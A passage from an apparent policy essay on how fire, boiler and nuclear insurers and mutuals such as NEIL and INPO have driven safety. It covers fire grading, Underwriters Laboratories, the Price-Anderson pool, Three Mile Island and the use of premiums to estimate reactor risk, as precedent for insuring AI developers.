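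Funding for this work roughly matched the formula. In 1907 the Board charged each member 0.05% of its premiums, or $5,000 for a company with $10 million in premiums, to raise about $100,000. By 1916 members carried about 90% of American fire insurance, so only about a tenth of the market was getting the benefit free. A member that evaded this charge would have saved almost nothing, whereas one that undercut the agreed prices could win a customer's whole premium. That is probably why members cooperated on safety long after they had failed to cooperate on price.

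The inspections became a formal grading system. According to *Origins of Public Protection Grading*, published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), insurers realised after the big fires that they needed to know in advance how well each community could limit its losses. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States* (1916) set out how to judge a town's fire defences and physical condition. Its descendant is the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which affects residents' premiums and is run by ISO, an organisation that grew out of the old price-setting bureaus. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the schedule as a precedent for grading AI systems.

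1. The Insurance Services Office gathers information about how the town handles emergency calls, how well it equips and trains its fire department, and how much water it can supply.
2. It compares these with standards from bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association and gives the town a score between 0 and 105.5.
3. Property insurers use the score when they set prices there. Other things being equal, a house in a town with a better score costs less to insure.
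4. If the town buys a better engine or a larger water main, its score can rise, and residents' premiums can then fall.

If 4,000 households in a town each pay $1,500 a year for insurance, and a higher score would cut that by 5%, together they would save $300,000 a year. That is enough to repay a $2.4 million water main in eight years, which gives the town's officials a reason to build it even if nobody remembers the last big fire. The score belongs to the town, so it stays the same when a resident changes insurer, and no insurer loses its share of the benefit by losing that customer.

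The Board tried to change buildings as well as towns. *Fire Protection History-Part 44* (Schulte, 2011) dates the Board's model building code for large cities to 1905 and its version for small towns to 1914. In 1907 the Board sent copies of a revised code to the mayor and fire chief of every city with more than 5,000 people.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers offer discounts for good grades because the grades work, and cite an estimate that adopting modern building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That estimate is weaker evidence for the grading than for the codes, since a town might adopt a code without any insurer grading it.

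### Electricity and Underwriters Laboratories

Around 1890 insurers noticed that the best buildings they insured were burning more often than before. Members of the National Board briefly wondered whether respectable merchants were committing arson, then realised that the cause was electric wiring. In August 1892 electrical inspectors from several insurers' associations met in the Board's rooms and agreed on a common code for installing it. By April 1901, 125 city governments were enforcing the code. Electrical fires still increased as more people used electricity, from 121 in 1890 to 750 in 1900 by one insurance journal's count.

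A wiring code is little use if the switches and sockets are dangerous. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, in 1894 to write standards for electrical and fire safety equipment and to test products against them. By 1916 its staff in Chicago were bursting fire hoses, burning roof coverings and running switches through a testing machine. Like the town grades, the mark on a tested product gives every insurer the same information. It also gives manufacturers a reason to make safer products, because retailers and wholesale buyers look for the mark.

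Trout and colleagues follow one standard from the laboratory into the law. Arcing, in which current jumps across a damaged wire, is a common cause of house fires. UL studied a device that detects arcing and cuts the power, and published a standard for it in 1996. The National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association drafts, required the device from 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Government engineers had estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires, but the decline would also reflect people replacing old wiring.

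It is hard to tell whether the insurers' joint work made America as a whole safer. Annual fire losses rose from $43 million in 1865 to more than $153 million in 1899, but the country was also building and insuring far more property. Around 1911 the National Fire Protection Association realised that losses were still growing because too few people were applying its standards, so it sent its secretary on a national speaking tour. City-wide fires did eventually stop. Baranoff attributes this to better construction and firefighting, both of which insurers had pressed for.

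### The trouble with competitors who cooperate

The price cartels provoked opposition. Ohio outlawed price-fixing by insurers in 1885, and 19 states had such laws by 1906. New Hampshire passed a law that included such a ban, inspired by a hotel owner who felt underpaid after a fire, and every out-of-state fire insurer stopped doing business there for four and a half years. Elsewhere the laws had limited effect, because insurers responded to bans on open agreements by setting up private bureaus that issued "advisory" prices.

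State officials became more tolerant of insurers cooperating on prices after seeing how they coped with the Baltimore and San Francisco fires. Insurers paid about 90% of what they owed in both cities, compared with 40% in Chicago, and Baranoff credits the higher, steadier prices that cooperation had allowed. In New York, a legislative committee spent 1910 and 1911 investigating whether insurers were profiteering and found that most fire insurers made only modest profits. It recommended letting their boards continue to set prices under state review. By the early 1920s, nearly thirty states regulated fire insurance prices in some way.

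The Supreme Court ruled in 1868 that insurance was not interstate commerce, so it was not subject to federal regulation. In 1944 the Court reversed itself in a case against an association that set prices across several southern states, and insurers became subject to federal antitrust law. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which let the states continue to regulate insurance and gave insurers a limited exemption from the antitrust statutes.

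The exemption did not preserve the old price boards for long. A Senate inquiry in 1959 concluded that competition should be the industry's main regulator, and by the 1970s the bureaus' prices were officially only advisory. Insurers could still share statistics, and most states wanted them to. Cooperation on research and data, which solves the problem in premise 2, has therefore lasted longer than the price agreements that kept rivals from undercutting an insurer that inspects. Any plan for competing insurers to pay jointly for safety work would have to comply with antitrust law.

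### One insurer for every building

If there is only one insurer, no rival can free ride on its safety work. The monopolist keeps all the money that a safer building code saves, because no competitor can undercut it or take the customers it has made safer.

Switzerland and much of Germany used public fire insurers. In a chapter in Zartman, an officer of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company described how the government insured ordinary buildings as soon as owners put them up. It divided fire losses among all owners in proportion to the value of their buildings, and it repaired or replaced what had burned instead of paying cash. In most Swiss cantons, a public insurer still has a monopoly on fire insurance for buildings.

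Those early public insurers had a strong reason to reduce fires overall, but they gave individual owners almost no reason to prevent their own. Someone with a thatched roof and a bad chimney paid as much as a careful neighbour whose house had the same value. An American insurer could charge riskier owners more, while a public insurer would have had to rely on building rules and fire brigades to reduce the risk. Customers also cannot leave a monopoly insurer if its service gets worse or it becomes expensive.

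Brearley reports that fires in six European countries cost 33 cents a person, against a normal $2 in the United States. He attributes much of the difference to law, so it should not all be credited to public insurance. In some European countries, a person whose fire spread could have to pay for the neighbour's losses and might go to prison. France, which had private insurers, also made people liable for fires they caused.

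Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for developers of the most capable AI models. The fire mutuals are a closer model for such an insurer than the Swiss cantons, because their members had to earn admission.

### What kept these bodies going

Losses prompted fire insurers to act together. The National Board revived after the Chicago fire, wrote its electrical code when its best customers' buildings began to burn, and sent out its engineers after the Baltimore fire. Between these losses, its members quickly lost interest in joint action. Sixty days after the Chicago fire, complaints of cheating on prices were already reaching New York.

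Between disasters, the insurers' work depended more and more on others. City governments enforced the electrical code. A 1911 New York law required insurers to submit uniform statistics, and in 1914 the Board created a permanent bureau to collect them. Courts, building codes and shops came to rely on the standards of UL, which still operates, although insurers no longer fund it. The Insurance Services Office became a for-profit company in 1997, and insurers no longer control it.

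The Factory Mutuals are the main exception. Their successor, FM, is still an insurer, and it still has its own claims to avoid.

The others also still depend partly on insurers. Town officials care about a fire score because it affects what residents pay for insurance, which it does only as long as insurers believe it predicts their losses. If insurers stopped using the score, engineers could go on grading towns, but mayors with tight budgets would have less reason to read their reports.

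## The American nuclear liability pool: judging a danger with few accidents to count

Fire insurers could learn from thousands of fires, but the insurers who considered covering nuclear power plants in the mid-1950s had no accidents at commercial plants to study, because private companies had not yet built any. According to Premise 3, an insurer can judge such a danger anyway. American insurers have now covered reactors for nearly seventy years, with one serious accident, so we can examine how well they have judged the danger.

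### Why no insurer would do it alone

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and insurers soon received inquiries about liability cover of $50 million to $100 million. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an insider's account from about 1959, Butler recalls that a $5 million limit was "a big deal" at the time. He guesses that all the world's insurers together would have offered at most $20 million on any one risk.

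Nobody knew how large a loss to plan for, either. In March 1957 the government published a study, written mostly at its Brookhaven laboratory, of the consequences if the fuel of a large reactor melted down completely. It estimated between zero and 3,400 deaths and between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the likelihood of such an accident, while others suggested a yearly chance for each large reactor of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

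Insurers formed two pools in the spring of 1956, one for stock companies and one for mutuals. By 1959 the stock pool had 141 members and the mutual pool had 105, and together they offered $60 million of cover per site. They charged the same prices, reinsured each other and inspected plants jointly. The stock pool later became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which is now the only pool writing this cover in the United States.

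Earlier pools had let their members keep the good risks and hand over the bad ones, and had lost money. This time the members agreed not to insure reactors outside the pool. They also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary liability policies, so that an insurer would not have to pay for the same accident again through, say, a valve maker's policy.

Against a possible $7 billion, $60 million was very little, and the power companies would not stake their own assets on the rest. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 added a government backstop, meaning a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. The government promised $500 million, and the Act capped everyone's combined liability at that sum plus the private cover, or $560 million for a large plant. In return, large power reactors had to carry as much private insurance as the market offered. (ANI now describes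 its founding as a response to the Act, but the pools came first by more than a year, while Congress was still holding hearings.)

The pools depended on that legal requirement. Most early reactors were small research machines, and the first federal rules required as little as $250,000 of cover for them. Butler writes that the pools might have closed at that point if they had not promised Congress they would cover future large reactors.

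The Act also concentrated the loss on one insurer by requiring the pool's policy to protect anyone who turned out to be liable, including the builder, the suppliers and even the owner of an aeroplane that crashed into the reactor. Because the pool pays no matter who is at fault, it has a reason to care about the whole plant.

### Who would pay today

The private layers have since grown. The table uses the figures in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a 2025 summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

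| Layer | Who pays | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | ANI | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.01 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more each | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No set amount |

An insurer collects a retrospective premium only after a loss. If an accident at one plant caused more than $500 million of damage, the owner of every other participating reactor would have to pay a share. Congress created this layer of coverage in the 1970s. The government's own $500 million promise lapsed for large reactors once the private layers exceeded it.

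ANI's share is about 3% of the total. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024), ANI's members keep roughly two-thirds of that share and pass the rest to the power companies' own mutual and to reinsurers abroad. No claim has ever reached the owners' layer.

### What the engineers look at

An ANI engineering director, Seth Breitmaier, described the inspections in WTW's *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by an insurance broker. His engineers have two aims, which are to make a claim less likely and to make sure that ANI can defend itself if one comes. For the main policy they examine how a plant:

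- monitors what it releases into air, soil and groundwater
- protects itself against fire
- handles and ships radioactive waste
- prepares for emergencies

For a separate policy that covers contractors' workers, they check how the plant measures radiation doses, controls contamination and trains people.

The pools' inspectors look mostly at the places where claims come from in an ordinary year. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explained that they concentrated on routine exposure at work because claims from it were becoming a more realistic source of loss for the pools. The payment record supports this. The pools paid about $522 million in claims from 1957 to 2018, and only about $71 million of that was for the one serious accident.

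Good dose records serve both of Breitmaier's aims. A plant can use them to find where its workers receive too much radiation, and ANI can use them to defeat a claim from a worker who was not overexposed. Premise 5 is that the insurer's effort reduces harm and not merely claims, and here the same inspection helps reduce both.

In the 1950s the pools based the starting price on the reactor's type, use, power, location and containment (the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if something fails). Population density still counts, and Breitmaier says an expensive neighbour such as a data centre can raise the price. ANI's engineers also give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge. An owner who doesn't address a hazard may pay more or, in a bad enough case, be unable to insure the site.

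Trout, drawing on 2022 research by John Gudgel, reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. He gives no figure for the strength of the correlation. The surcharges broadly fall on the plants that other inspectors worry about, which is reassuring, but it's not clear that ANI identified those plants independently. Its engineers follow the NRC's work and review INPO's when they can, and in American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* the pool says it stays in touch with both to avoid duplicating effort. If ANI's rating partly copies theirs, the three would agree even if ANI's own visits turned up nothing.

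ANI also spends a much smaller share of its income on inspection than the boiler insurers did. In Butler's breakdown, 5% of the premium went to inspection, compared with 3.5% for ordinary liability insurance and about 41% for boilers around 1940. If the share is still 5%, the average 2025 site premium of $1.5 million would pay for $75,000 of inspection a year. Breitmaier calls ANI a small team with limited resources.

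ANI puts about 75% of the premium into a reserve for ten years, uses the reserve only for claims and related expenses, and then returns part of what is left. The pools designed this plan to avoid income tax on money they were saving for a catastrophe. Butler mentions that the plan also corrects the price automatically if it was too high.

Refunds depend on the whole industry's losses. If 58 sites (the number the pools insured in 2019) paid equal premiums, a $58 million claim would cut each site's refunds by $1 million, and the site that caused it would lose no more than the others. Each owner therefore benefits when the others are careful. Only the rating factor raises a careless owner's own bill.

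ANI has an unusually strong sanction, which is to refuse cover. A large reactor cannot operate without this cover, and ANI believes that it is the only seller, so an owner it refused could not go to a rival, as British boiler owners could in 1870. Like the Swiss fire monopolies, ANI also has no rival to undercut it. ANI does refuse some business. Palaia (2021), an ANI vice president, said the pool was unlikely to cover the government's existing nuclear sites, many of which had "long histories of troubled operations". But Breitmaier also says that ANI never wants to be the reason a project is delayed, so it probably doesn't threaten to refuse cover lightly.

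### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

When the Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979, the pools had $140 million of liability cover in place. Their staff arrived the next day and opened an office on 31 March. They paid about $1.2 million in living expenses to 3,170 people who had left their homes, and lost wages to 636. In 1981 they settled a large group of lawsuits for $25 million, of which $5 million went to a public health fund. By 1997 the pools had paid roughly $70 million, including $28 million in expenses rather than compensation. The last litigation ended in 2003.

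The damage to the plant itself cost insurers far more. The property insurers expected to pay their full limit of $300 million. Most of the insured loss was therefore damage to the owner's own property, as it had been with boilers.

The insurance payment went well, but premise 1 is about prevention. The pools had money at stake at Three Mile Island and periodically inspected the plants they covered, and the accident happened anyway. One accident can't show that the inspections were useless, since nobody knows what they prevented elsewhere. But little on Breitmaier's list concerns how control-room staff handle a fault, and ANI seems to rely on the NRC and INPO to check much of that. Shavell gave operator training as his example of something an insurer cannot easily check.

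The accident also did not hurt the insurers much. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the NRC, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) looked through the 1979 annual reports of ANI's members and found that most barely mentioned it, and that hurricanes and tornadoes often got more space. They calculated that the largest possible loss from one accident in 1980, on property and liability cover combined and after reinsurance, was about 4% of a year's profits for the insurers they examined, and well under 1% of their net worth. But many electric utilities' reports featured the accident prominently, and the utilities went on to build their own inspection system.

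Pooling divides a loss into shares that each member can easily bear, so few of the members' managers will think about it. ANI's engineers can still do a good job, because inspecting reactors is all they are paid to do, but they are motivated more by professional duty than by fear of ruin.

The federal regulator, the NRC, was also monitoring Three Mile Island. Every large American power reactor has both an NRC licence and ANI's cover, so nobody can compare insured plants with similar uninsured ones. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, fairly treats the arrangement as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, so all three share responsibility for the safety record. The government's own nuclear sites are the nearest comparison, and they have worse safety records. But many of them are old, some had military uses, and ANI turned them down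 because of their troubles, so we can't tell from their record what difference ANI's cover would have made.

### Reading odds from a price

If insurers charge more for what they think is more dangerous, their prices should show how dangerous they think a reactor is. Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, tried to judge the danger this way in 1973, when he testified at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island.

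*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes how Denenberg used insurance prices to estimate the chance of a large reactor accident. Insurers charged $32,500 a year for the first $1 million of cover on a typical reactor, and less for each further million, until the price levelled off at $1,000. Denenberg assumed that 58% of the premium, or $580 of that $1,000, went toward claims. An insurer that collects $580 a year to cover a $1 million loss breaks even if the loss happens once in about 1,700 years. Denenberg therefore put the chance of an accident large enough to reach the top of the cover at 1 in 1,700 for each year a reactor operates.

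The official estimate came in 1975 from the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, often called the Rasmussen report after its director. The study listed the events that could start an accident and traced each through a tree of possible failures, multiplying the probabilities along the way. It put the chance of serious core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With this method, overlooking a sequence of failures always makes the total too low.

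Wood compared the government's and the insurers' risk estimates with what happened. The Rasmussen report's figures implied that an accident causing as much damage to the public as Three Mile Island should occur about once in 33,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island happened after 500. Insurance prices for the relevant layer of cover implied about one such accident in 1,060 reactor-years, so the insurers underestimated the risk by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66.

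Chernick and colleagues used the prices of 1981. Their model says that a premium R has to cover expected claims plus expenses, so that

R = P × S × A / (F × (1 − N))

where P is the yearly chance of a major claim, S its average size, F the share of all losses that come from major claims, N the share of the premium that goes on expenses, and A an adjustment for everything else, such as interest and refunds. Solving for P takes a few steps.

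1. The average premium for a site with one reactor was $380,000. Subtracting 30% for expenses leaves $266,000.
2. Major claims made up about 99% of past losses, nearly all of it from Three Mile Island, so about $263,000 was there to pay for them.
3. The authors took a major claim to be anything from $25 million up to the $160 million limit, averaging $73 million to $93 million.
4. Dividing one by the other gives one major claim every 277 to 353 reactor-years.

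An insurer holds the premium for about two and a half years before paying a major claim. At 1980 interest rates the money would grow by 31% in that time and could pay for more accidents, which raises the implied danger. Refunds lower it by between 4% and 34%, because some of the premium was never meant to pay for accidents. With both adjustments, the implied danger is about 1 in 220 to 1 in 410. Trout takes 1 in 400 from this study, fifty times the Rasmussen figure, and treats it as a sign of how accurate insurers were in advance.

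### What else is in the price

The insurers set the 1981 prices after Three Mile Island, so those prices can't show foresight. By February 1981, American light-water reactors, the standard type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident. Anyone who knew that could have estimated the risk at about 1 in 500 per reactor-year without insuring anything.

Denenberg's figure does come from before the accident, but it has a worse problem, because he calculated it from the pools' minimum price. According to Butler, the pools set the price of the first million of coverage by judging each reactor, then applied a fixed scale to the rest, with a minimum of $1,000 per million for power reactors. The 1973 prices follow the same scale, which would have put the highest layers at about $812, so the minimum applied instead. Denenberg would have calculated 1 in 1,700 whether the insurers thought a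 large accident had a chance of 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 3 million. Wood suspected this, knowing that the pools' manager had said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million.

The pools had very little evidence when they first set their prices, a process Butler calls "flying by the seat of your pants". Their committees looked at how ocean liners and New York's suspension bridges were insured, but learned nothing conclusive. They also considered what banks charged for a stand-by loan, which is a promise to lend money if the borrower ever needs it. Banks charged 0.25% to 0.5% of the promised sum each year.

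ANI's average premium in 1981 was 0.24% of its limit, almost exactly what a bank charged its best customers in the 1950s. Applying the same arithmetic to the bank charge (deducting 30% and assuming that each loss uses up the whole sum) gives odds of 1 in 290 to 1 in 570, even though the charge had nothing to do with nuclear accidents.

| What the estimate comes from | What it counts | Chance per reactor-year |
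|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | Serious core damage | 1 in 20,000 |
| Minimum price of cover, 1973 | A claim of $40 million or more | 1 in 1,700 |
| Accident record to February 1981 | Three Mile Island | 1 in 517 |
| Average premium, 1981, before adjustments | A claim averaging $73 million to $93 million | 1 in 277 to 1 in 353 |
| Bank charges for stand-by loans, 1950s | Nothing nuclear | 1 in 290 to 1 in 570 |

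The premium might be mainly a charge for promising a large sum. Chernick and colleagues thought any such charge was small, because the possible loss was small beside the insurers' wealth, but they admitted they could not measure the charge. The refunds support them to some extent, since an insurer that returns most of the premium after a decade with few claims is not earning much for the use of its capital. But the refunds also make the price weaker evidence of what insurers believed. ANI has reason to guess high, because it gives back any excess ten years later, while its members lose money if it charges too little.

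The insurers' high guesses were still better than the government's estimate. If the Rasmussen figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been right, the chance of an accident within 517 reactor-years would have been about 2.5%. At 1 in 1,700 it would have been 26%, and at 1 in 400 it would have been 73%. One accident is enough to make the Rasmussen figure look doubtful, but not enough to show which of the insurers' figures was best.

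More evidence came from accidents that nearly happened. The NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) took events at reactors that could have led to core damage, estimated the chance that each would have done so, and added up the chances for each year. Suppose that 70 reactors have ten such events in a year, each with a 1 in 50 chance of causing core damage. That is 0.2 expected accidents in 70 reactor-years, or 1 in 350 reactor-years. Using near misses makes up for the shortage of accidents, much as Hartford's counts of cracked plates did. Trout takes the results to show that the insurers' estimates had been more accurate than the official ones.

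The industry disputed an earlier study of the same kind. In 1982 an INPO team that included people from the utilities concluded that the study had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of thirty (NRC 1983). If a similar correction applied to 1 in 400, the estimate would be 1 in 12,000, much closer to the Rasmussen report. INPO's members had an interest in a low number. The team also gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island, which makes sense for predicting the next accident but not for judging the danger before 1979. It added the reactor-years from 1979 to 1982 without adding the near misses from those years.

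The danger seems to have fallen since then. About 70 American reactors were operating in 1981 and 94 are now, which adds up to about 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. There has not been another meltdown in that time, though a rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about ten. By the rule of three, the rate over this period was probably below about 1 in 1,300 reactor-years.

ANI's price per dollar of cover has hardly changed, even though the safety record has improved so much. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit, compared with 0.24% in 1981. Owners may have received some of the saving as refunds, and population growth around the plants may have made a claim more expensive. But a price this steady looks more like a customary charge for capital than a regularly updated estimate of the danger.

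As further evidence of the insurers' growing skill, Trout argues that they have been keeping more of the risk and passing less to reinsurers. This has been true since 1981, when they reinsured about half of it abroad. But Butler reports that primary insurers supplied about 70% of the capacity in the 1950s, so today's two-thirds is roughly where they began. Much of the public record on the pool also comes from the pool itself. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) credit ANI's own experts with significant contributions to their report to Congress, *The Price-Anderson Act*.

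The limit on ANI's cover is better evidence, and it does not favour the insurers. Trout concedes that ANI has not substantially raised the limit since 1957 after inflation, and it has actually fallen. American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold, so the original $60 million would be about $660 million today, while ANI offers $500 million. The owners' layer has reduced the need for more cover, but Wood pointed out in 1981 that insurers had shown no interest in finding new ways to offer much more.

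ANI's $500 million limit on losses restricts what anyone can learn from its prices. The NRC has compiled estimates of what a severe accident could cost people outside the plant that range from about $6 billion to $57 billion. ANI would lose the same amount at either end, so it has no financial reason to work out which is more likely.

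## Mutual insurers: companies that insure and inspect one another

American Nuclear Insurers seems to leave much of the checking of control-room staff to others. People who run reactors are better placed to do it, and they have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s.

Premise 4 is that the insured accept monitoring and act on what the inspectors find. Many customers don't, like the British owners who kept running boilers their insurers had rejected. A mutual insurer should have less trouble with this because its customers own it.

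### What changes when customers own the insurer

When claims fall, a mutual's members get the saving back through refunds or lower premiums. They also have less to fear from an inspection. According to *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance*, economists who study conflicts between owners and customers suggest that stock insurers should be more opportunistic towards their customers than mutuals are.

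Members in the same trade also know things an outside engineer has to learn. They can recognise a badly run plant, lend it experts, embarrass its managers and, in the end, refuse to insure it. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* notes that some mutuals begin when firms in one trade think they are safer than average and don't want to pay for other firms' accidents, which is roughly how the Factory Mutuals began. It also cites the economist Göran Skogh's theory of sharing losses that nobody can predict. Sixty owners of similar reactors can agree that each will pay a sixtieth of the cost of an accident without knowing whether its yearly chance is 1 in 400 or 1 in 20,000. A mutual therefore needs only a weaker version of premise 3, the premise that an insurer can judge danger without accidents to count.

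A mutual can also raise money differently. Laux and Muermann, in *Mutual versus stock insurers*, argue that a mutual, unlike a stock insurer, can offer cover at a fair price without capital up front, because its policyholders also back its policies financially.

But shared ownership does little to make a member careful about its own plant. Suppose 60 equal members insure one another fully, and one of them could spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent $5 million in expected claims. The group would gain $4 million, but the member's own share of the saving would be $5 million divided by 60, or about $83,000, so it would not spend the money. In general, a precaution that costs c and saves the group b is worthwhile for the group when b > c, but for one of n equal members only when b/n > c. Each member still wants the others to be careful, so a mutual needs some way to make its members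 take precautions.

### How reactor owners grade one another

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the reactor owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which is a non-profit body and not an insurer. Thirty years on, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether oil companies should copy INPO, and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011).

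INPO reviewed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one review. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up the results. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

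This costs much more than an insurer's inspection. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or $1.5 million per site, roughly twenty times the estimate for American Nuclear Insurers. (INPO's money also pays for other work, such as accrediting training programmes.)

INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and revealed every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why then and there. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, whose company owned a nuclear plant, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

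### The insurer behind the grades

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plant owners' mutual, pays for damage to its members' plants. It insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the credit rating agency AM Best (2024). The Three Mile Island accident cost property insurers several times what it cost liability insurers, so NEIL could lose a lot even in an accident that hurts nobody outside the plant.

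NEIL charges less to insure sites with top INPO grades, which restores some of the incentive to be careful that owners lose when they share losses. It also expects every member to belong to INPO. Clark (2015), in *Errata*, sent the NRC a 2014 NEIL policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. The policy ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the owner's membership and the owner doesn't tell NEIL within five business days. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an owner who left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and no owner has tried.

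The same policy gives NEIL other powers:

- If its engineers find a dangerous condition, they can ask the owner to shut down the equipment, and NEIL can suspend cover on that equipment at once if the owner refuses.
- If a site breaks one of NEIL's mandatory standards, NEIL can raise the premium or the share of each loss that the owner pays.
- If the owner disputes a decision, it can ask for a non-binding opinion from a panel of five people who work for other members.

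South Texas paid $4.785 million a year for $1.5 billion of cover. NEIL could also demand up to ten times that premium, or $47.85 million, if that year's losses exhausted its funds. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for the same plant set the multiple at five and the maximum demand at $6.6 million. If NEIL had no savings, a $1.5 billion loss would cost each of 60 equal members $25 million.

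AM Best reports that NEIL has never used this power. NEIL aims to keep enough money to cover two losses at the policy limit, and it can stop paying refunds, so members would probably lose their refunds well before they got a bill. It also requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, because a member might be bankrupt by the time it had to pay.

### Peach Bottom

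The clearest example of INPO's influence is at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's reviewers found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They rated the plant 5 a year later and 4 in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigation collected allegations against essentially all the control-room operators. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

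*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's inspectors with reporting the sleeping and prompting the NRC's order. In his letter, Pate instead wrote that six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to work alongside the shifts, told the NRC after their complaints to managers achieved nothing. The review teams had seen low standards and weak supervision, but his chronology doesn't mention sleeping until the shutdown. The teams may have missed it because operators probably behave better while 20 visitors are watching.

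INPO was more effective after the shutdown. The company blamed the plant's staff, but INPO told the company's directors that senior management was at fault. When the company resisted showing INPO its investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. His reviewer found seven inches of interview records and no written analysis. Pate then asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, saying that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, citing Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, says that both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs because of INPO's warnings.

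That is more than any boiler or fire insurer in this history managed to do to a customer. But it took three years, and the NRC had already closed the plant, which reportedly cost the company $58 million. NEIL, the insurer, had required the company, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors, and the company told INPO to do so in November 1984. NEIL therefore probably knew about the decline from the start, but none of the 31 entries in Pate's chronology records NEIL doing anything about it.

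### Why the owners waited until 1979

Devanney, who wants cheaper nuclear power and rates INPO's inspectors far above the NRC's, says the owners realised they were insuring one another only after Three Mile Island. The insurance did predate the accident. The shared policy, under which every owner helps pay for a large accident at any plant, took effect on 1 August 1977, according to the eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, which reprints it in the federal regulations. Within weeks of that date, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, about 18 months before one stuck in much the same way at Three Mile Island. A supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants, and the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know it.

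The owners had little money at stake in one another's accidents, though. Each could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and only for damage above the pools' own cover. With about 70 reactors and official odds of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, an owner should have expected a serious accident somewhere once in 286 years. Even if every such accident used up the full $5 million, the expected cost was $17,500 a year per reactor, or $1.2 million for the whole industry. *Reason* magazine's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* puts INPO's first annual budget at $11 million. On those figures, the shared premiums alone would not have justified that budget.

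In 1973 a group of utilities formed their own property insurer, Nuclear Mutual Limited, but owning it together did not lead them to create anything like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* quotes Rees's finding that each utility behaved like "an island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident.

Three Mile Island cost the other owners nothing in shared premiums, because the damage to the public stayed within the pools' cover. It still hurt them, because new development stopped and, a year later, American reactors were running only about 60% of the time. The owners seem to have started policing one another because one company's mistake could ruin the business for all of them, and the insurance gave them a means of enforcement.

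By 2010 reactors were running more than 90% of the time. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, and *Changing Business as Usual* also reports fewer emergency shutdowns. But Devanney attributes much of the 1980s rise in running time to demand catching up after the industry had built too many plants, and the NRC was tightening oversight over the same period.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

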